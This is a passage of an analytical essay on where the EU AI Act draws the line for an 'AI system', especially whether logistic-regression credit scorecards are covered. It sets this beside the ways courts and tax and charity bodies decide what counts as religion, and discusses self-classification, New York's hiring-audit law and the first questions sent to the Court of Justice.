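| Level | What the data determine | Example | If plain regression is outside | If plain regression is inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
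| 0 | Nothing | Hand-written rules | Outside | Outside |
| 1 | The numbers in a fixed formula | Plain logistic regression | Outside | Inside |
| 2 | Which of several prepared options to use | Regression that selects its own variables | Unclear | Inside |
| 3 | The structure of the rule | Decision tree | Inside | Inside |
| 4 | The features the model works with | Deep neural network | Inside | Inside |

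They then built two credit scorecards from the same public dataset of 150,000 borrowers. For the first, an algorithm chose which facts to use and split each into bands, such as ranges of monthly income. For the second, the researchers chose the facts and the bands themselves after studying tables of past defaults. Both scorecards used logistic regression to set the final weights. Poretschkin and Naeven rate a system by its most data-driven part, so the first scorecard is at level 3 and the second at level 1.

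The scorecards gave very similar results. The first reached 0.852 and the second 0.850 on a common measure of how well a score ranks reliable borrowers above unreliable ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One recent bill paid between 30 and 59 days late lowered an applicant's score by 21 points on the first scorecard and 22 on the second. Since 20 points double the odds of repayment, the late payment would roughly halve the applicant's odds on either scorecard.

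On the banks' reading of paragraph 42, only the first scorecard is clearly AI. A lender could take it outside the definition by having an analyst replace the algorithm's bands with new ones. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, completely overruling the algorithm's bands would be enough, but merging two similar ones would not. Applicants would hardly notice the change, but the lender would escape all the duties that apply to high-risk credit scoring. *How many neurons must a system compute before you can call it AI* (2025), a post on the law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge, calls this sort of all-or-nothing outcome a "regulatory cliff".

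The German Banking Industry Committee accepts that a regression cannot be judged in isolation. It would treat the whole system as AI if other components materially shape the decision, for example by choosing the facts in a way that fixed rules do not fully determine. That test might well cover the first scorecard, in which case the banks' position would exclude fewer of their credit models than the phrase "logistic regression is excluded" suggests.

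### Averages and the test of performance

Poretschkin and Naeven built the scorecards from the records of borrowers, about 6.7 per cent of whom had defaulted. A program that gave every applicant this figure would count as simple prediction and so fall outside the definition. That exclusion seems right, since the program couldn't help a lender decide whom to refuse.

The excluded chess program is far more elaborate than a credit model, but people wrote its method and scoring formula, and nothing in it comes from data. The average comes from data but does not distinguish between applicants. A logistic regression gets its weights from data and ranks applicants, so neither example is a good argument for excluding it.

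The Commission's stated reason for excluding simple prediction is less convincing than its examples. It places systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule" outside the definition "due to its performance", even if they technically use machine learning. Taken literally, this would exclude a neural network that predicts loan defaults no better than a simple average does. A lender that relied on such a network would reject applicants for no good reason, and those applicants would need the Act's protection more than most. The developer could not know whether the Act applied until it had tested the system, and the answer might change with new data.

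The wording may also exclude logistic regression for another reason. If regression counts as a "basic statistical learning rule", it falls outside the definition, and so does any more complicated model that performs no better. The Commission probably did not intend this, because nearly all its examples are averages or similar baselines. It could instead have excluded programs that give the same answer for everyone. That exclusion would still need care, because an average default rate for each postcode is still an average, and a lender could use it to refuse loans to whole neighbourhoods.

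### Long use as a reason for exclusion

In paragraph 42 the Commission says that a system may be basic data processing if it "has been used in consolidated manner for many years". The finance industry emphasises this criterion, and the German Association of Actuaries points to three decades of standard use. MLex's *Insurers seek to exclude their risk-assessment models from EU’s AI Act* (2026) reports that the EU's insurance supervisor, the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority (EIOPA), says insurers have used generalised linear models since the 1980s. ICCL replies that the length of use should be irrelevant, and the law firm Linklaters, in *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”*, calls it "hardly a principled basis" for a definition.

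The best reason to consider a method's age is that people learn how a method fails by using it. After thirty years, supervisors know what to look for in a regression, and banks have routines for checking one. But a regulator who cares about this can ask directly whether anyone understands and supervises the model. The European Central Bank (2026) relies mainly on reasons of this kind, arguing that people can fully explain a generalised linear model through a small, stable set of numbers and that banking supervisors already examine such models closely. These reasons relate to the purpose of the Act, but they do not settle the matter, because a lender can fully explain a formula and still treat people unfairly with it.

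A new product can also be built with an old technique. A lender that fits a logistic regression next week to data it has just bought from a shopping app will have an untested model, however old the method. The Commission also applies the criterion inconsistently. It counts early medical expert systems as AI, although they date from the 1970s, and researchers were training simple neural networks in the 1950s. If long use took a technique outside the definition, today's chatbots would eventually fall outside it too, and the law would repeat the pattern McCarthy complained about, in which people stop calling something AI once it works.

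Another possible reason for considering a system's age is to avoid disrupting systems that firms already use, but the Act has a separate provision for that. The Commission notes in a footnote to paragraph 42 that a transitional clause protects systems on the market before 2 August 2026, which was the cut-off date when it adopted the guidelines.

The US tax authority counts a distinct religious history in favour of an organisation that wants to be a church, whereas long use helps software avoid being classed as an AI system. Age favours established faiths and software in both cases, because religious status usually brings a benefit and AI status brings duties.

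A religion's age is a poor test of whether its followers need free exercise protection, because a first-generation believer can suffer as much as anyone from having to violate a religious duty. Age is slightly more useful for detecting fraud, since an ancient church was not founded to avoid today's taxes. It lacks even this modest use in AI law, because the age of logistic regression is no evidence that a lender using it is careful or honest.

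### Attempts to change the guidelines

Financial supervisors seem unsure that paragraph 42 excludes regression. According to the Actuarial Association of Europe (2025), EIOPA had cited the guidelines in an opinion as excluding linear and logistic regression. But in November 2025 the banking supervision arm of the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote that there was "no clarity yet" on whether logistic regression is AI under the Act. In March 2026 the ECB asked legislators to expressly exclude generalised linear models used for credit scoring from the high-risk category, and suggested that the Commission could also clarify its guidelines. On 13 April EIOPA's chair, Petra Hielkema, asked for similar clarifications for insurance in a letter that the Actuarial Association of Europe (2026) welcomed.

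Ten days later the German Banking Industry Committee said it had seen signs that the EU's AI Office, the part of the Commission responsible for the Act, might be reconsidering its interpretation and might extend the definition to common statistical methods. It asked the Commission to confirm the earlier one, which firms had relied on when investing.

None of this had led the Commission to revise its guidelines by the summer. In June the German Association of Actuaries was still treating the July 2025 guidelines as current, and July's amendments to the Act did not change Article 3(1). On 10 July EIOPA wrote to the Commission again, this time with a technical annex (*Letter and technical annex on the exclusion of GLMs and GAMs*, 2026). The Commission has also drafted separate guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to Hadjistyllis's *EC Guidelines on Classifying High-Risk AI Systems*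 (2026), these guidelines also discuss the definition of an AI system and will determine whether models for pricing life and health insurance fall under the Act.

### How consistently people apply the definition

There is little direct evidence on whether different people would classify the same software in the same way. In the closest study of practitioners, Schnitzer and colleagues built a web tool that takes users through the Act's categories and tried it on 78 employees of a large industrial company. In the first phase, they watched eleven people classify systems from their own work. These users often found it difficult to tell whether their system met the definition of an AI system, even though the tool simplified the definition's wording. Of the ten who later answered a questionnaire, only half agreed that they felt confident classifying a system with the tool.

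The researchers collected these data before the Commission published its guidelines, which may have helped since. Each participant also classified a different system, so the study can show that participants hesitated, but not whether they would disagree about the same system.

*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (2026) compared five experts' judgments of two programs based on their documentation, though the experts judged the level of risk and not whether the programs met the definition. All five considered a hiring tool high-risk. Three considered a segmentation tool high-risk, one thought the Act prohibited it, and one could not tell. The sample is too small to give a rate of agreement. A better test of Article 3(1) would be to ask several national authorities to classify Poretschkin and Naeven's two scorecards and see whether they agree.

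## Relying on what believers and companies say about themselves

A regulator reviewing a firm's decision about whether its product meets Article 3(1) has to start largely from the firm's own account. Judges in religion cases are in a similar position, because a claimant is usually the only witness to his own beliefs. They have often asked whether he sincerely holds a belief, without asking whether it is true and, where possible, without asking whether it is religious. This sincerity test works tolerably well for religion but is much less useful for AI, partly because claimants want their beliefs to count as religious, whereas companies often gain by denying that their products are AI systems.

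### Honest belief and true belief

The U.S. Supreme Court distinguished the sincerity of a religious belief from its truth in *United States v. Ballard* (1944). Guy Ballard and his family led the I Am movement, which taught that spiritual beings called ascended masters had chosen them as messengers. They also claimed to have healed hundreds of people and raised money by mail. After Guy Ballard died, prosecutors charged his wife Edna, his son Donald and others with mail fraud, alleging eighteen false statements.

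The trial judge told the jurors to decide only whether the defendants honestly believed that Jesus had appeared and dictated some of the movement's writings, not whether he really had. The jury convicted, but an appeals court ordered a new trial because it thought prosecutors had to prove that at least some of the statements were false. Justice William Douglas's majority opinion, reproduced on the legal website Syfert, held that the trial judge had been right to keep the question of truth from the jury. Douglas wrote that "men may believe what they cannot prove," and reasoned that if jurors could try the Ballards' doctrines, they could also try the miracles of the New Testament.

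*Ballard* didn't quite decide that courts may test sincerity, though lawyers often cite it for that. The Ballards had argued that the jury should not have considered their good faith either, and Douglas sent their remaining arguments back to the appeals court. (In 1946 the Supreme Court dismissed the indictment because officials had kept women off the juries.) *Seeger*, two decades later, clearly treated sincerity as a question of fact.

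Chief Justice Harlan Stone, dissenting from Douglas's opinion, would have upheld the convictions because a person's state of mind is a fact that people can lie about. Justice Robert Jackson also dissented. He thought the Ballards' teachings "nothing but humbug" but would have dismissed the case because he did not see how a jury could separate what someone believes from what is believable. The best proof that a healer is lying is that nobody recovered, and the jury could not consider it. He also expected jurors who found a doctrine absurd to conclude that nobody could honestly hold it.

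The U.S. Supreme Court case *Thomas v. Review Board of the Indiana Employment Security Division* (1981) concerned Eddie Thomas, a Jehovah's Witness who worked in a foundry that made sheet steel. His employer closed the foundry and moved him to a department that made tank turrets, and he quit because he believed his religion forbade him to make weapons. Indiana's highest court refused him unemployment benefits, pointing out that he was "struggling" with his beliefs, that he was willing to make steel that might end up in a tank, and that another Witness at the plant had no objection to the turrets. It called his decision a "personal philosophical choice", which is very close to what Chief Justice Burger had written about Thoreau in *Yoder*.

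Burger also wrote the opinion in *Thomas*, ruling for Thomas. He wrote that judges should not reject Thomas's line between making steel and making turrets as unreasonable, or decide which of two Witnesses understood their faith better. They had to ask only whether Thomas quit because of "an honest conviction" that his religion forbade the work. Burger allowed that a claim might be so bizarre and so clearly nonreligious in motivation that the Constitution would not protect it, but he gave no example.

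Canada's Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Syndicat Northcrest v Amselem* (2004). Orthodox Jewish residents of a Montreal apartment building had put up succahs, temporary huts for the festival of Sukkot, on their balconies, against the building's rules. The trial judge had relied on a rabbi's evidence that Jewish law did not require the residents to have their own huts. The residents won five to four in the Supreme Court (Carter, 2004, *Supreme Court of Canada Adopts Broad View of Religious Freedom*).

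Department of Justice Canada's *Section 2(a)*, an official guide to this part of the constitution, sets out the test that followed. A claimant must sincerely believe in a practice that has a "nexus with religion", and the government's interference with it must be more than trivial. The practice need not match official doctrine. Judges consider whether the claimant is a credible witness and whether the belief fits the claimant's other current religious practices, but they should not hear expert evidence about sincerity. The claimant must, however, prove the interference objectively.

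Judges have good reason to like this approach, because courts routinely decide what people believed or intended, and finding that one claimant is lying does not insult anyone else's faith. But a sincerity test lets a court avoid defining religion only when the claimant fails it. Frank Africa was sincere, so Judge Adams still had to decide whether MOVE's beliefs were religious. Thomas's case was easier because he belonged to a widely recognised faith. Canada's test requires a "nexus" with religion, so its courts may have to answer the same question in a harder case. Even Justice Murphy, in the Australian Scientology case, did not treat a group's description of itself as enough.

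### How judges detect a false claim

Courts generally believe people who testify to a sincere religious belief, according to *Boo Hoo for the rest of us* (2010), a law professor's post on the blog Dorf on Law. The post describes an exception, Judith Kuch, who faced charges involving LSD and marijuana. Kuch was "primate of the Potomac" in the Neo-American Church, which claimed about 20,000 members, called its clergy Boo Hoos and treated psychedelic drugs as its sacrament.

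In *United States v. Kuch* (1968), Judge Gerhard Gesell accepted that some people have religious experiences on such drugs, but he found the church's handbook less convincing. The church's symbol was a three-eyed toad, its key was a bottle opener, and one of its official songs was "Row, Row, Row Your Boat". He concluded that a desire to use drugs for their own sake held the group together, and that it had adopted the attributes of religion for tactical purposes.

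Kuch offered no evidence of what she herself believed and relied on her rank. Under the church's handbook, leaders were to admit anyone, "no matter what you suspect his motives to be", so membership proved nothing about a member's beliefs. This was a strong reason to reject her claim. The church's jokes were a weaker reason, since people can mock established churches and still take their own visions seriously. Gesell also looked beyond sincerity. He declined to call the church a religion, partly because he saw no solid evidence of belief in a supreme being. That was an odd requirement, because three years earlier *Seeger* had extended the draft exemption for religious objectors to people without a traditional belief in God. He also held that the drug laws would have applied to Kuch even if her faith were genuine.

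*United States v. Quaintance* is a cleaner example. Danuel Quaintance founded the Church of Cognizance in 1991, and it taught that marijuana is a deity and a sacrament. Border agents later stopped him and his wife Mary in New Mexico, along with a courier, Timothy Kripner, whose car contained about 172 pounds of marijuana. The trial judge heard ten witnesses and found that the couple's beliefs were neither religious under the *Meyers* factors nor sincere. On appeal, Judge Neil Gorsuch (2010), in *United States v. Quaintance*, upheld the finding of insincerity and therefore did not have to decide whether the beliefs were religious. He relied on four pieces of evidence:

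- Kripner testified that the couple regarded marijuana as a business and had complained that some "bad weed" would hurt it;
- they had arranged the trip to raise $100,000 in bail for Mary's brother, whom police had caught with another 338 pounds;
- they enrolled Kripner in the church the night before he collected the drugs and gave him a certificate as a church courier, without asking whether he shared their beliefs;
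- they also bought cocaine, which suggested that their use of marijuana might be recreational too.

The Quaintances replied that they had professed their beliefs in public for years, that they lived modestly, and that their church condemned selling marijuana. The judge's findings about their business probably weakened the last point.

Gorsuch's reasoning partly answers Jackson's objection in *Ballard*, because he never had to consider whether marijuana is a deity. All four pieces of evidence concerned what the Quaintances did and what they stood to gain. Such evidence can show insincerity well enough when a claimant has an ordinary motive to lie and has left a record of their actions.

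The method is less reliable when there is little record to check. Canada's labour board for federal employees, the FPSLREB, heard a grievance from Mr Bedirian, who had objected to COVID-19 vaccination on grounds he connected with his religion. The board found his religious claims insincere because his grounds kept shifting and sometimes contradicted each other. He had also accepted vaccination before his employer put him on unpaid leave, which the board treated as relevant but not decisive. These are reasonable signs of insincerity, but the board added that he had not shown that his reluctance was consistent with a comprehensive system of faith in which he actively took part. *Amselem* protects beliefs that belong to no established system, so this reason comes close to reintroducing a definition of religion as a test of sincerity.

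### Self-classification in the AI Act

Under the AI Act, a provider first decides for itself whether its software is an AI system. If it is, and its intended use is on the Act's high-risk list, the provider may still conclude that the system is not high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 6(4) will require the provider to document this second conclusion before selling the system and to show the documentation to a national authority on request.

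The Act imposes no such duty on the first decision, although a provider gains more from that decision. A bank that decides its logistic regression is not an AI system falls outside the Act altogether and need not write down why.

Article 80 contains something close to a sincerity test, but it affects the penalty and not whether the rules apply. If an authority finds that a provider wrongly classified a system as not high-risk, the provider must bring the system into compliance, whatever it believed. If the provider misclassified the system to avoid the rules, it also faces a fine.

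Testing sincerity makes sense for the exemption in *Thomas*, which exists to spare people from acting against their consciences, because only a person who really holds the belief can suffer that harm. This reasoning doesn't extend to AI regulation. A job applicant whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects is equally badly off whether or not the vendor honestly thought the tool was ordinary software. A firm can also be sincere and mistaken, and there is no reason to think that either side in the dispute over logistic regression is lying.

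### Employers that exempt themselves

The best evidence on self-classification comes from New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021*, which regulates automated tools for hiring and promotion. Since July 2023, an employer that uses such a tool has had to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates.

The law's definition begins with a list of techniques that, as quoted in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), includes machine learning, statistical modelling and data analytics. An employer would struggle to argue that its scoring software used none of them, but could avoid the law through another part of the definition. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the law applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and companies are essentially left to judge whether theirs do.

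Rules the city adopted in 2023 narrowed this phrase. It now broadly requires that a tool's score be the only factor in the decision, outweigh every other factor, or overrule a conclusion that people reached on other grounds. Suppose a recruiter sees a ranking of two hundred applicants and interviews the top ten. The employer can say that she also read their CVs and that the ranking merely informed her. Nobody outside the company can tell how much weight she gave it, and she may not know herself.

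*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than one employer in twenty had published an audit, but this doesn't show how many broke the law. An employer that posts nothing may not use AI in hiring, may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool, or may be ignoring the law. Jacob Metcalf, one of the study's authors, said that employers have "almost unlimited discretion" over whether they are in scope, according to NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024).

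Employers also have a reason to use that discretion. The researchers suggested that lawyers may advise a company that breaking the law is less risky than publishing an audit that rejected applicants could use in a discrimination suit. Fines start at $500, according to *NYC Local Law 144* (Langley, 2026). If companies follow such advice, the published audits will tend to be flattering. Gutierrez and Metaxa (2025) tried to collect every audit that employers had made public in the law's first sixteen months and found only 116.

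In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of how New York City had enforced Local Law 144, its AI hiring law, from July 2023 to June 2025 (Timko and Schmidt, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). Among 32 companies, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The auditors called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by the blog 100 Percent Bronx, 2025). The department agreed to adopt most of the auditors' recommendations.

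The study and the audit show that when companies may exempt themselves without telling anyone, an inspector cannot distinguish a mistaken exemption from a correct one. They do not prove that employers lied about whether the law covered them. The 17 instances were only potential violations, and a more active department would probably have caught some of them under the same definition. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city government also relies on its own agencies to disclose which AI tools they use, though an agency has less to gain than an employer by leaving one out.

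### Churches and companies that want the label

Religious claimants usually need their beliefs to count as religious. Thomas needed this to receive unemployment pay, and the Quaintances needed it to stay out of prison. The Transcendental Meditation movement in *Malnak* was an exception. False claims in religion law typically come from people who want to be covered by the definition, and courts use the sincerity test to detect that kind of fraud.

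Organisations can also want religious status for reasons that have little to do with belief. In 2020 the IRS, the US tax authority, agreed to treat the Family Research Council, a conservative Christian advocacy group in Washington, as an association of churches. This exempted the group from filing an annual return that would have made information about it public, including what it pays its leaders. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported the change in 2022. The Council had told the IRS that it held chapel services at its offices, but when a ProPublica reporter phoned to ask about them, a staff member said there was no church service.

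A sincerity test would not help here, because even if the Council's leaders are sincere Christians, that would not make an advocacy group a church. The tax authority has to ask about facts, such as whether a congregation meets, and it learned many of them from the applicant's own answers.

Customers and investors will pay for AI, so companies claim to use it. In January 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission found that Presto Automation had made misleading statements about its system for taking orders at drive-through restaurants. Presto had said the system eliminated the need for people to take orders, but people had to intervene in the vast majority of orders.

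Three months later, federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They alleged that he had raised over $40 million by telling investors that AI completed customers' purchases, when contractors in the Philippines completed them by hand and the automation rate was effectively zero. Also in April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, accused Workado of advertising its AI-text detector as 98 per cent accurate when it had been only 53 per cent accurate in testing.

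None of these cases required a legal definition of AI, because the agencies compared a specific promise with what the product did. In *Ballard*, Jackson contrasted religious claims with "representations of secular fact in commerce", and companies' statements about AI are of the second kind. An investigator may therefore test them, for example by counting how many restaurant orders a person had to take, whereas she may not examine whether Saint Germain spoke to Guy Ballard.

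The same company may be tempted both to claim and to deny that it uses AI. A lender could advertise "AI-powered" loans to customers and tell its financial supervisor that its model is only basic data processing. Both statements might be honest, since advertisers use "AI" more loosely than the definition in Article 3(1) allows.

### Holding a company to its own records

A regulator could use this conflict by presuming that a product sold as AI is an AI system unless the firm selling it shows otherwise. The firm would then have to give up AI as a selling point or explain why its advertisement doesn't mean what it appears to mean.

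The AI Act already relies on companies' own statements to help decide whether a system is high-risk. The answer depends largely on the system's "intended purpose", which Article 3(12) defines by reference to the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A vendor that advertises a tool for ranking job applicants will struggle to convince an authority later that the tool was meant for something else. But the Act has no equivalent rule for deciding whether the tool is an AI system.

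Such a presumption would have to be rebuttable. If the charges against Saniger are accurate, Nate's product was largely a call centre, and a definition that treated it as AI because of its publicity would be over-inclusive. The presumption would also miss models that banks and employers build for their own use and never advertise, and vendors could easily avoid it by deleting the word "AI" from their websites. Marketing claims are therefore better used to decide whether to investigate a product than to decide whether it is AI.

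Technical records are stronger evidence because people create them while doing the work, often before anyone is arguing about classification. The cash and the courier's certificate were stronger evidence in *Quaintance* for much the same reason. The development files for Poretschkin and Naeven's two credit scorecards would show whether an algorithm or an analyst had chosen the income bands. A bank also needs accurate files to maintain its model, so it would harm itself by falsifying them. Whether plain logistic regression "infers" is a question of law that the files cannot settle, but they would at least let the bank and the authority argue about the same facts.

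The Act requires detailed technical documentation only for high-risk systems, so a firm that has decided its product is not an AI system does not have to prepare any. Legislators could fix much of this problem by extending the duty in Article 6(4) to that decision. Anyone who supplies software for a use on the high-risk list, and thinks it is not an AI system, would have to write down why. This would take a lender perhaps two pages, and it would not apply to a shop that forecasts ice-cream sales.

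New York could similarly require every employer that scores applicants by computer to publish either an audit or a short explanation of why the law does not cover its tool. Some employers would still publish nothing, and the city would need inspectors to find them. But the students who checked 391 employers would have seen which ones had exempted themselves and why. The city could also check whether the explanations were true, whereas the jury in *Ballard* was not allowed to decide whether the defendants' beliefs were true.

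## Which bodies decide, and how a definition is revised

If a lender writes down why its model is not an AI system, an authority or a court still has to decide whether the reason is good. The religion cases suggest that it matters which body decides and whether it publishes its reasons. A tax office, a charity regulator and a drug agency have all had to rule on unfamiliar religious groups, but only some of them left a record that the next applicant could use.

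### Scientology and the American tax authority

The IRS recognised the Church of Scientology of California as tax-exempt in 1957 and withdrew the exemption ten years later. The church challenged the withdrawal, but the Tax Court upheld it in 1984. The court found that the church was run largely as a business, that its income enriched its founder, L. Ron Hubbard, and his family, and that it had conspired to obstruct the IRS. An appeals court agreed in 1987 that the income had been used for private benefit.

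Scientologists pay fixed prices for "auditing", a form of one-to-one spiritual counselling, and some deducted the payments from their taxable income as gifts to a church. In *Hernandez v. Commissioner* (1989), the Supreme Court held that a payment in return for a session is not a gift. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor dissented, pointing out that the IRS let other believers deduct what they paid for pews or for tickets to Jewish High Holy Day services.

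None of these rulings depended on whether Scientology was a religion. Other churches could still learn from them that the law barred a founder from living off a church's income and made it risky to charge a fixed price for a service. Later claimants could also use an argument from O'Connor's dissent.

In October 1993, the IRS recognised Scientology's main organisations as tax-exempt and kept the terms secret. Under those terms, which the *Wall Street Journal* published four years later, the church paid $12.5 million and dropped its lawsuits against the agency. The *New York Times* reported in 1997 that the IRS had negotiated through a special committee, outside its normal procedures, and had told the analysts reviewing the church's applications to ignore the substantive issues. The IRS never explained how Scientology met the agency's fourteen criteria for a church.

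The settlement benefited both sides by ending 25 years of litigation, but it caused trouble for other taxpayers. Michael and Marla Sklar, an Orthodox Jewish couple, deducted part of their children's school fees as the cost of religious education. They argued that the IRS now allowed Scientologists to deduct auditing, despite *Hernandez*, and had to treat Jews equally. The agency would not disclose the agreement in court. Courts ruled against the Sklars in 2002 and 2008, holding that the tax code did not allow their deduction, whatever the IRS had promised Scientologists. In the first case Judge Barry Silverman asked, "Why is Scientology training different from all other religious training?" He thought the court did not need to answer, and the IRS had published nothing that would have helped it do so.

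### Reasoned decisions at the Charity Commission

The Charity Commission, which registers charities in England and Wales, has handled similar applications more openly. Three of its published decisions span a change in the law.

In 1999 the Charity Commission for England and Wales refused to register the Church of Scientology as a charity. It accepted that Scientologists believe in a supreme being, but found that auditing and training, their central practices, were not worship. It also found too little benefit to the public, partly because these practices were private.

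In 2006, Parliament adopted new wording that made clear that a religion need not have a god. The Commission then issued guidance requiring a god or spiritual principle, worship or reverence, a cohesive and serious set of beliefs, and a beneficial moral framework. The Druid Network, whose members revere nature as sacred, met these requirements in 2010 after an inquiry of about four years.

In 2016, the Charity Commission decided that the Temple of the Jedi Order did not meet the criteria for a religion in charity law. The Temple's beliefs come from the *Star Wars* films and include the existence of the Force, an energy that connects all things. The Commission found that people could follow Jediism as a secular philosophy, that members could adapt it to suit themselves, and that it lacked the kind of common moral framework that charity law requires.

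A critic could say that the Force is no less spiritual than the nature that Druids revere. Based on the Commission's reasons, one could reply that the Druids showed a shared practice of reverence, while the Jedi showed a set of ideas that members could accept or reject. Whether or not this is convincing, a third group can read both decisions and work out what evidence to bring.

Published reasons also show when a decision has become outdated. In 1999 the Commission refused to register Scientology as a charity, partly because of a narrow idea of worship that the Supreme Court later abandoned for marriage law in *Hodkin*. If the church applied again, its lawyers could argue that this reason no longer holds, and they would know that they still had to answer the Commission's objection about public benefit.

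Applicants can also appeal a refusal to a specialist tribunal. Before 2008, they had to go to the High Court. An official who expects an appeal has a reason to write a decision that another person can follow.

### A sealed agreement in Iowa

The Iowaska Church of Healing formed in Iowa in 2018 to use ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic tea like the one in *O Centro*. According to Marijuana Moment, a news site, it asked the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) for a religious exemption in 2019. The IRS refused its application for tax-exempt status because the church's sacrament was illegal.

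According to Thomson Reuters' *Ayahuasca Church's Tax Exempt Status Denial Appeal Should Not Be Reheard*, the IRS told an appeals court that it could not make exceptions to the drug laws, and that only the Attorney General, the DEA or a federal court could. But the DEA had not answered the church. A group can therefore be denied tax-exempt status without anyone deciding whether it is a religion, because the body that could decide does nothing.

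The church sued the DEA over the delay. Law360's page on *In re: Iowaska Church of Healing* records that appeals judges seemed sceptical of the agency's excuses in November 2025, and that the church complained of further delay two months later. In June 2026 the Justice Department told the court that the two sides had reached an agreement. Phillip Smith (2026), in *Daily Drug War Digest*, explains that Iowa's pharmacy board also had to give its approval, which came in October. Law360's *After Litigation, Ayahuasca Church Gets DEA Registration* then reported that the DEA had registered the church.

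The lawsuit seems to have worked, since the DEA had gone more than five years without deciding and then settled within months of a hearing that went badly for it. The agreement, however, is under seal. *Psychedelic Church's Secret Agreement With DEA* (Kauffman, 2026) quotes the parties' view that secrecy protects "important public and privacy interests". Some details, such as where the church stores a controlled drug, probably should stay private. But sealing the reasons for the exemption also prevents other churches from learning whether Iowaska's theology, its members' sincerity or the security of its drug storage persuaded the DEA.

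Harris Sliwoski's *DEA Gives Church Green Light on Ayahuasca*, a law firm's post about a different church, Gaia, makes the same complaint. A court's opinion shows other churches which arguments succeed and fail, but they cannot rely on what Gaia told the DEA. The government has also resisted attempts to use one settlement as a guide to another. During the Iowa case, the Justice Department played down its earlier deal with an ayahuasca church in Arizona, according to Marijuana Moment.

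A national authority under the AI Act could easily do something similar. Suppose it reviews a lender's credit model, meets with the lender's engineers, and privately agrees that the model is not an AI system. Neither a competitor with an identical model nor an authority in another country would learn of the decision. The Act requires authorities to protect trade secrets, but they could explain why a fixed formula does or does not infer without publishing the formula.

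### Who may change what in the AI Act

The AI Act divides the power to revise its scope among several bodies:

| What may need revising | Who can revise it | How |
|---|---|---|
| The guidelines on Article 3(1) | The Commission | It can rewrite them whenever it thinks this necessary |
| The high-risk uses in Annex III | The Commission | By delegated act, but new uses must fall within the areas already listed |
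| The conditions under which a listed use is not high-risk | The Commission | By delegated act, without lowering the overall level of protection |
| The computing threshold and Annex XIII criteria for models with systemic risk | The Commission | By delegated act |
| The definition in Article 3(1) | The European Parliament and the member states' governments | By a new regulation, which the Commission must first propose |

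The Parliament and the governments have three months to object to a delegated act, and either can extend this by another three. The Commission had wanted the power to amend its 2021 list of techniques this way, but the final Act gives it no power to amend the definition in Article 3(1).

This arrangement keeps an important decision with elected legislators, but it makes revision slower. The Act took more than three years from proposal to adoption. Amendments can be faster. The Commission proposed the July 2026 changes in November 2025, about eight months earlier. Those changes left Article 3(1) alone, even though banks, actuaries and supervisors had complained for months about logistic regression. The legislators evidently had time to act, but they may have preferred to leave the problem to the guidelines, which can be corrected without a vote.

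Even if the Commission revised its guidelines to exclude all logistic regressions from the definition, a court could still hold that Article 3(1) covers them. Only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively for the whole Union, and it does so mainly when a national court asks. Any national court may ask, and a court whose decisions cannot be appealed normally must. The Court of Justice then explains what the law means, and the national court applies that interpretation to the facts.

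A lender that dislikes the guidelines probably cannot sue the Commission over them directly. In a 2021 case brought by the French banking federation, the Court of Justice held that guidelines from the EU's banking regulator could not be challenged directly, because they did not bind anyone. A national court could still ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid. The lender would therefore need a real dispute first, perhaps with an authority that had ordered it to comply or with a customer it had refused.

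### The first questions for the Court of Justice

A court in Sofia sent the first two sets of questions about the AI Act. Both arose from fairly ordinary disputes, and neither concerns the definition of an AI system.

C-806/24 began when Yettel, a Bulgarian telecoms company, sued a customer over an unpaid phone bill. The customer replied that the company's automatic method of calculating charges came under Article 86(1) of the AI Act, as the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech describes. Article 86(1) gives people a right to an explanation when a high-risk AI system contributes to a decision that significantly affects them. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) prints all seventeen questions. They include whether the customer may learn which algorithm produced the invoices and whether a judge may demand the source code. Several mention an "Article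 3(1)", but this refers to two consumer-protection directives, not the AI Act.

The questions are worded as if the billing software were covered, which is doubtful. A program that multiplies a monthly fee by the months left on a contract follows rules that people wrote, and recital 12 excludes such programs. Billing phone customers is not a listed high-risk use either. The Court could therefore clarify the definition when explaining why Article 86(1) does not apply, but it could also rely only on the list of high-risk uses, without interpreting Article 3(1).

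Case C-245/25, a dispute between two insurers, comes closer. The evidence includes an expert's report that relied on software, which MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026) describes as simulating a road accident from data the expert enters. The first of ten questions, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, asks whether "high-risk AI system" includes a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" and helps an expert write a report for a court.

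Because the question says "or", a simple yes from the Court would cover any automated program used in this way, including a crash simulator that only applies equations of motion. A careful answer would first say that software must be an AI system before it can be a high-risk one, and might then explain what inference requires. But the Court could more easily avoid both points. The relevant entry in Annex III covers systems that judicial authorities use, or that others use on their behalf, to research and interpret facts and law. EU Law Radar points out that an expert is not a judicial authority, so on a literal reading the answer is no, whatever the software does.

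The same commentary suggests that the Court may not read the entry so literally. In *SCHUFA* (2023), a data-protection case, a German credit agency calculated the probability that a customer would repay, and a bank decided whether to lend. The Court held that the agency's calculation was itself an automated decision if the bank relied on it heavily. A court that disregarded this formal division of work might also disregard the difference between a regression and a decision tree, though *SCHUFA* concerned how a score was used, not how it was built.

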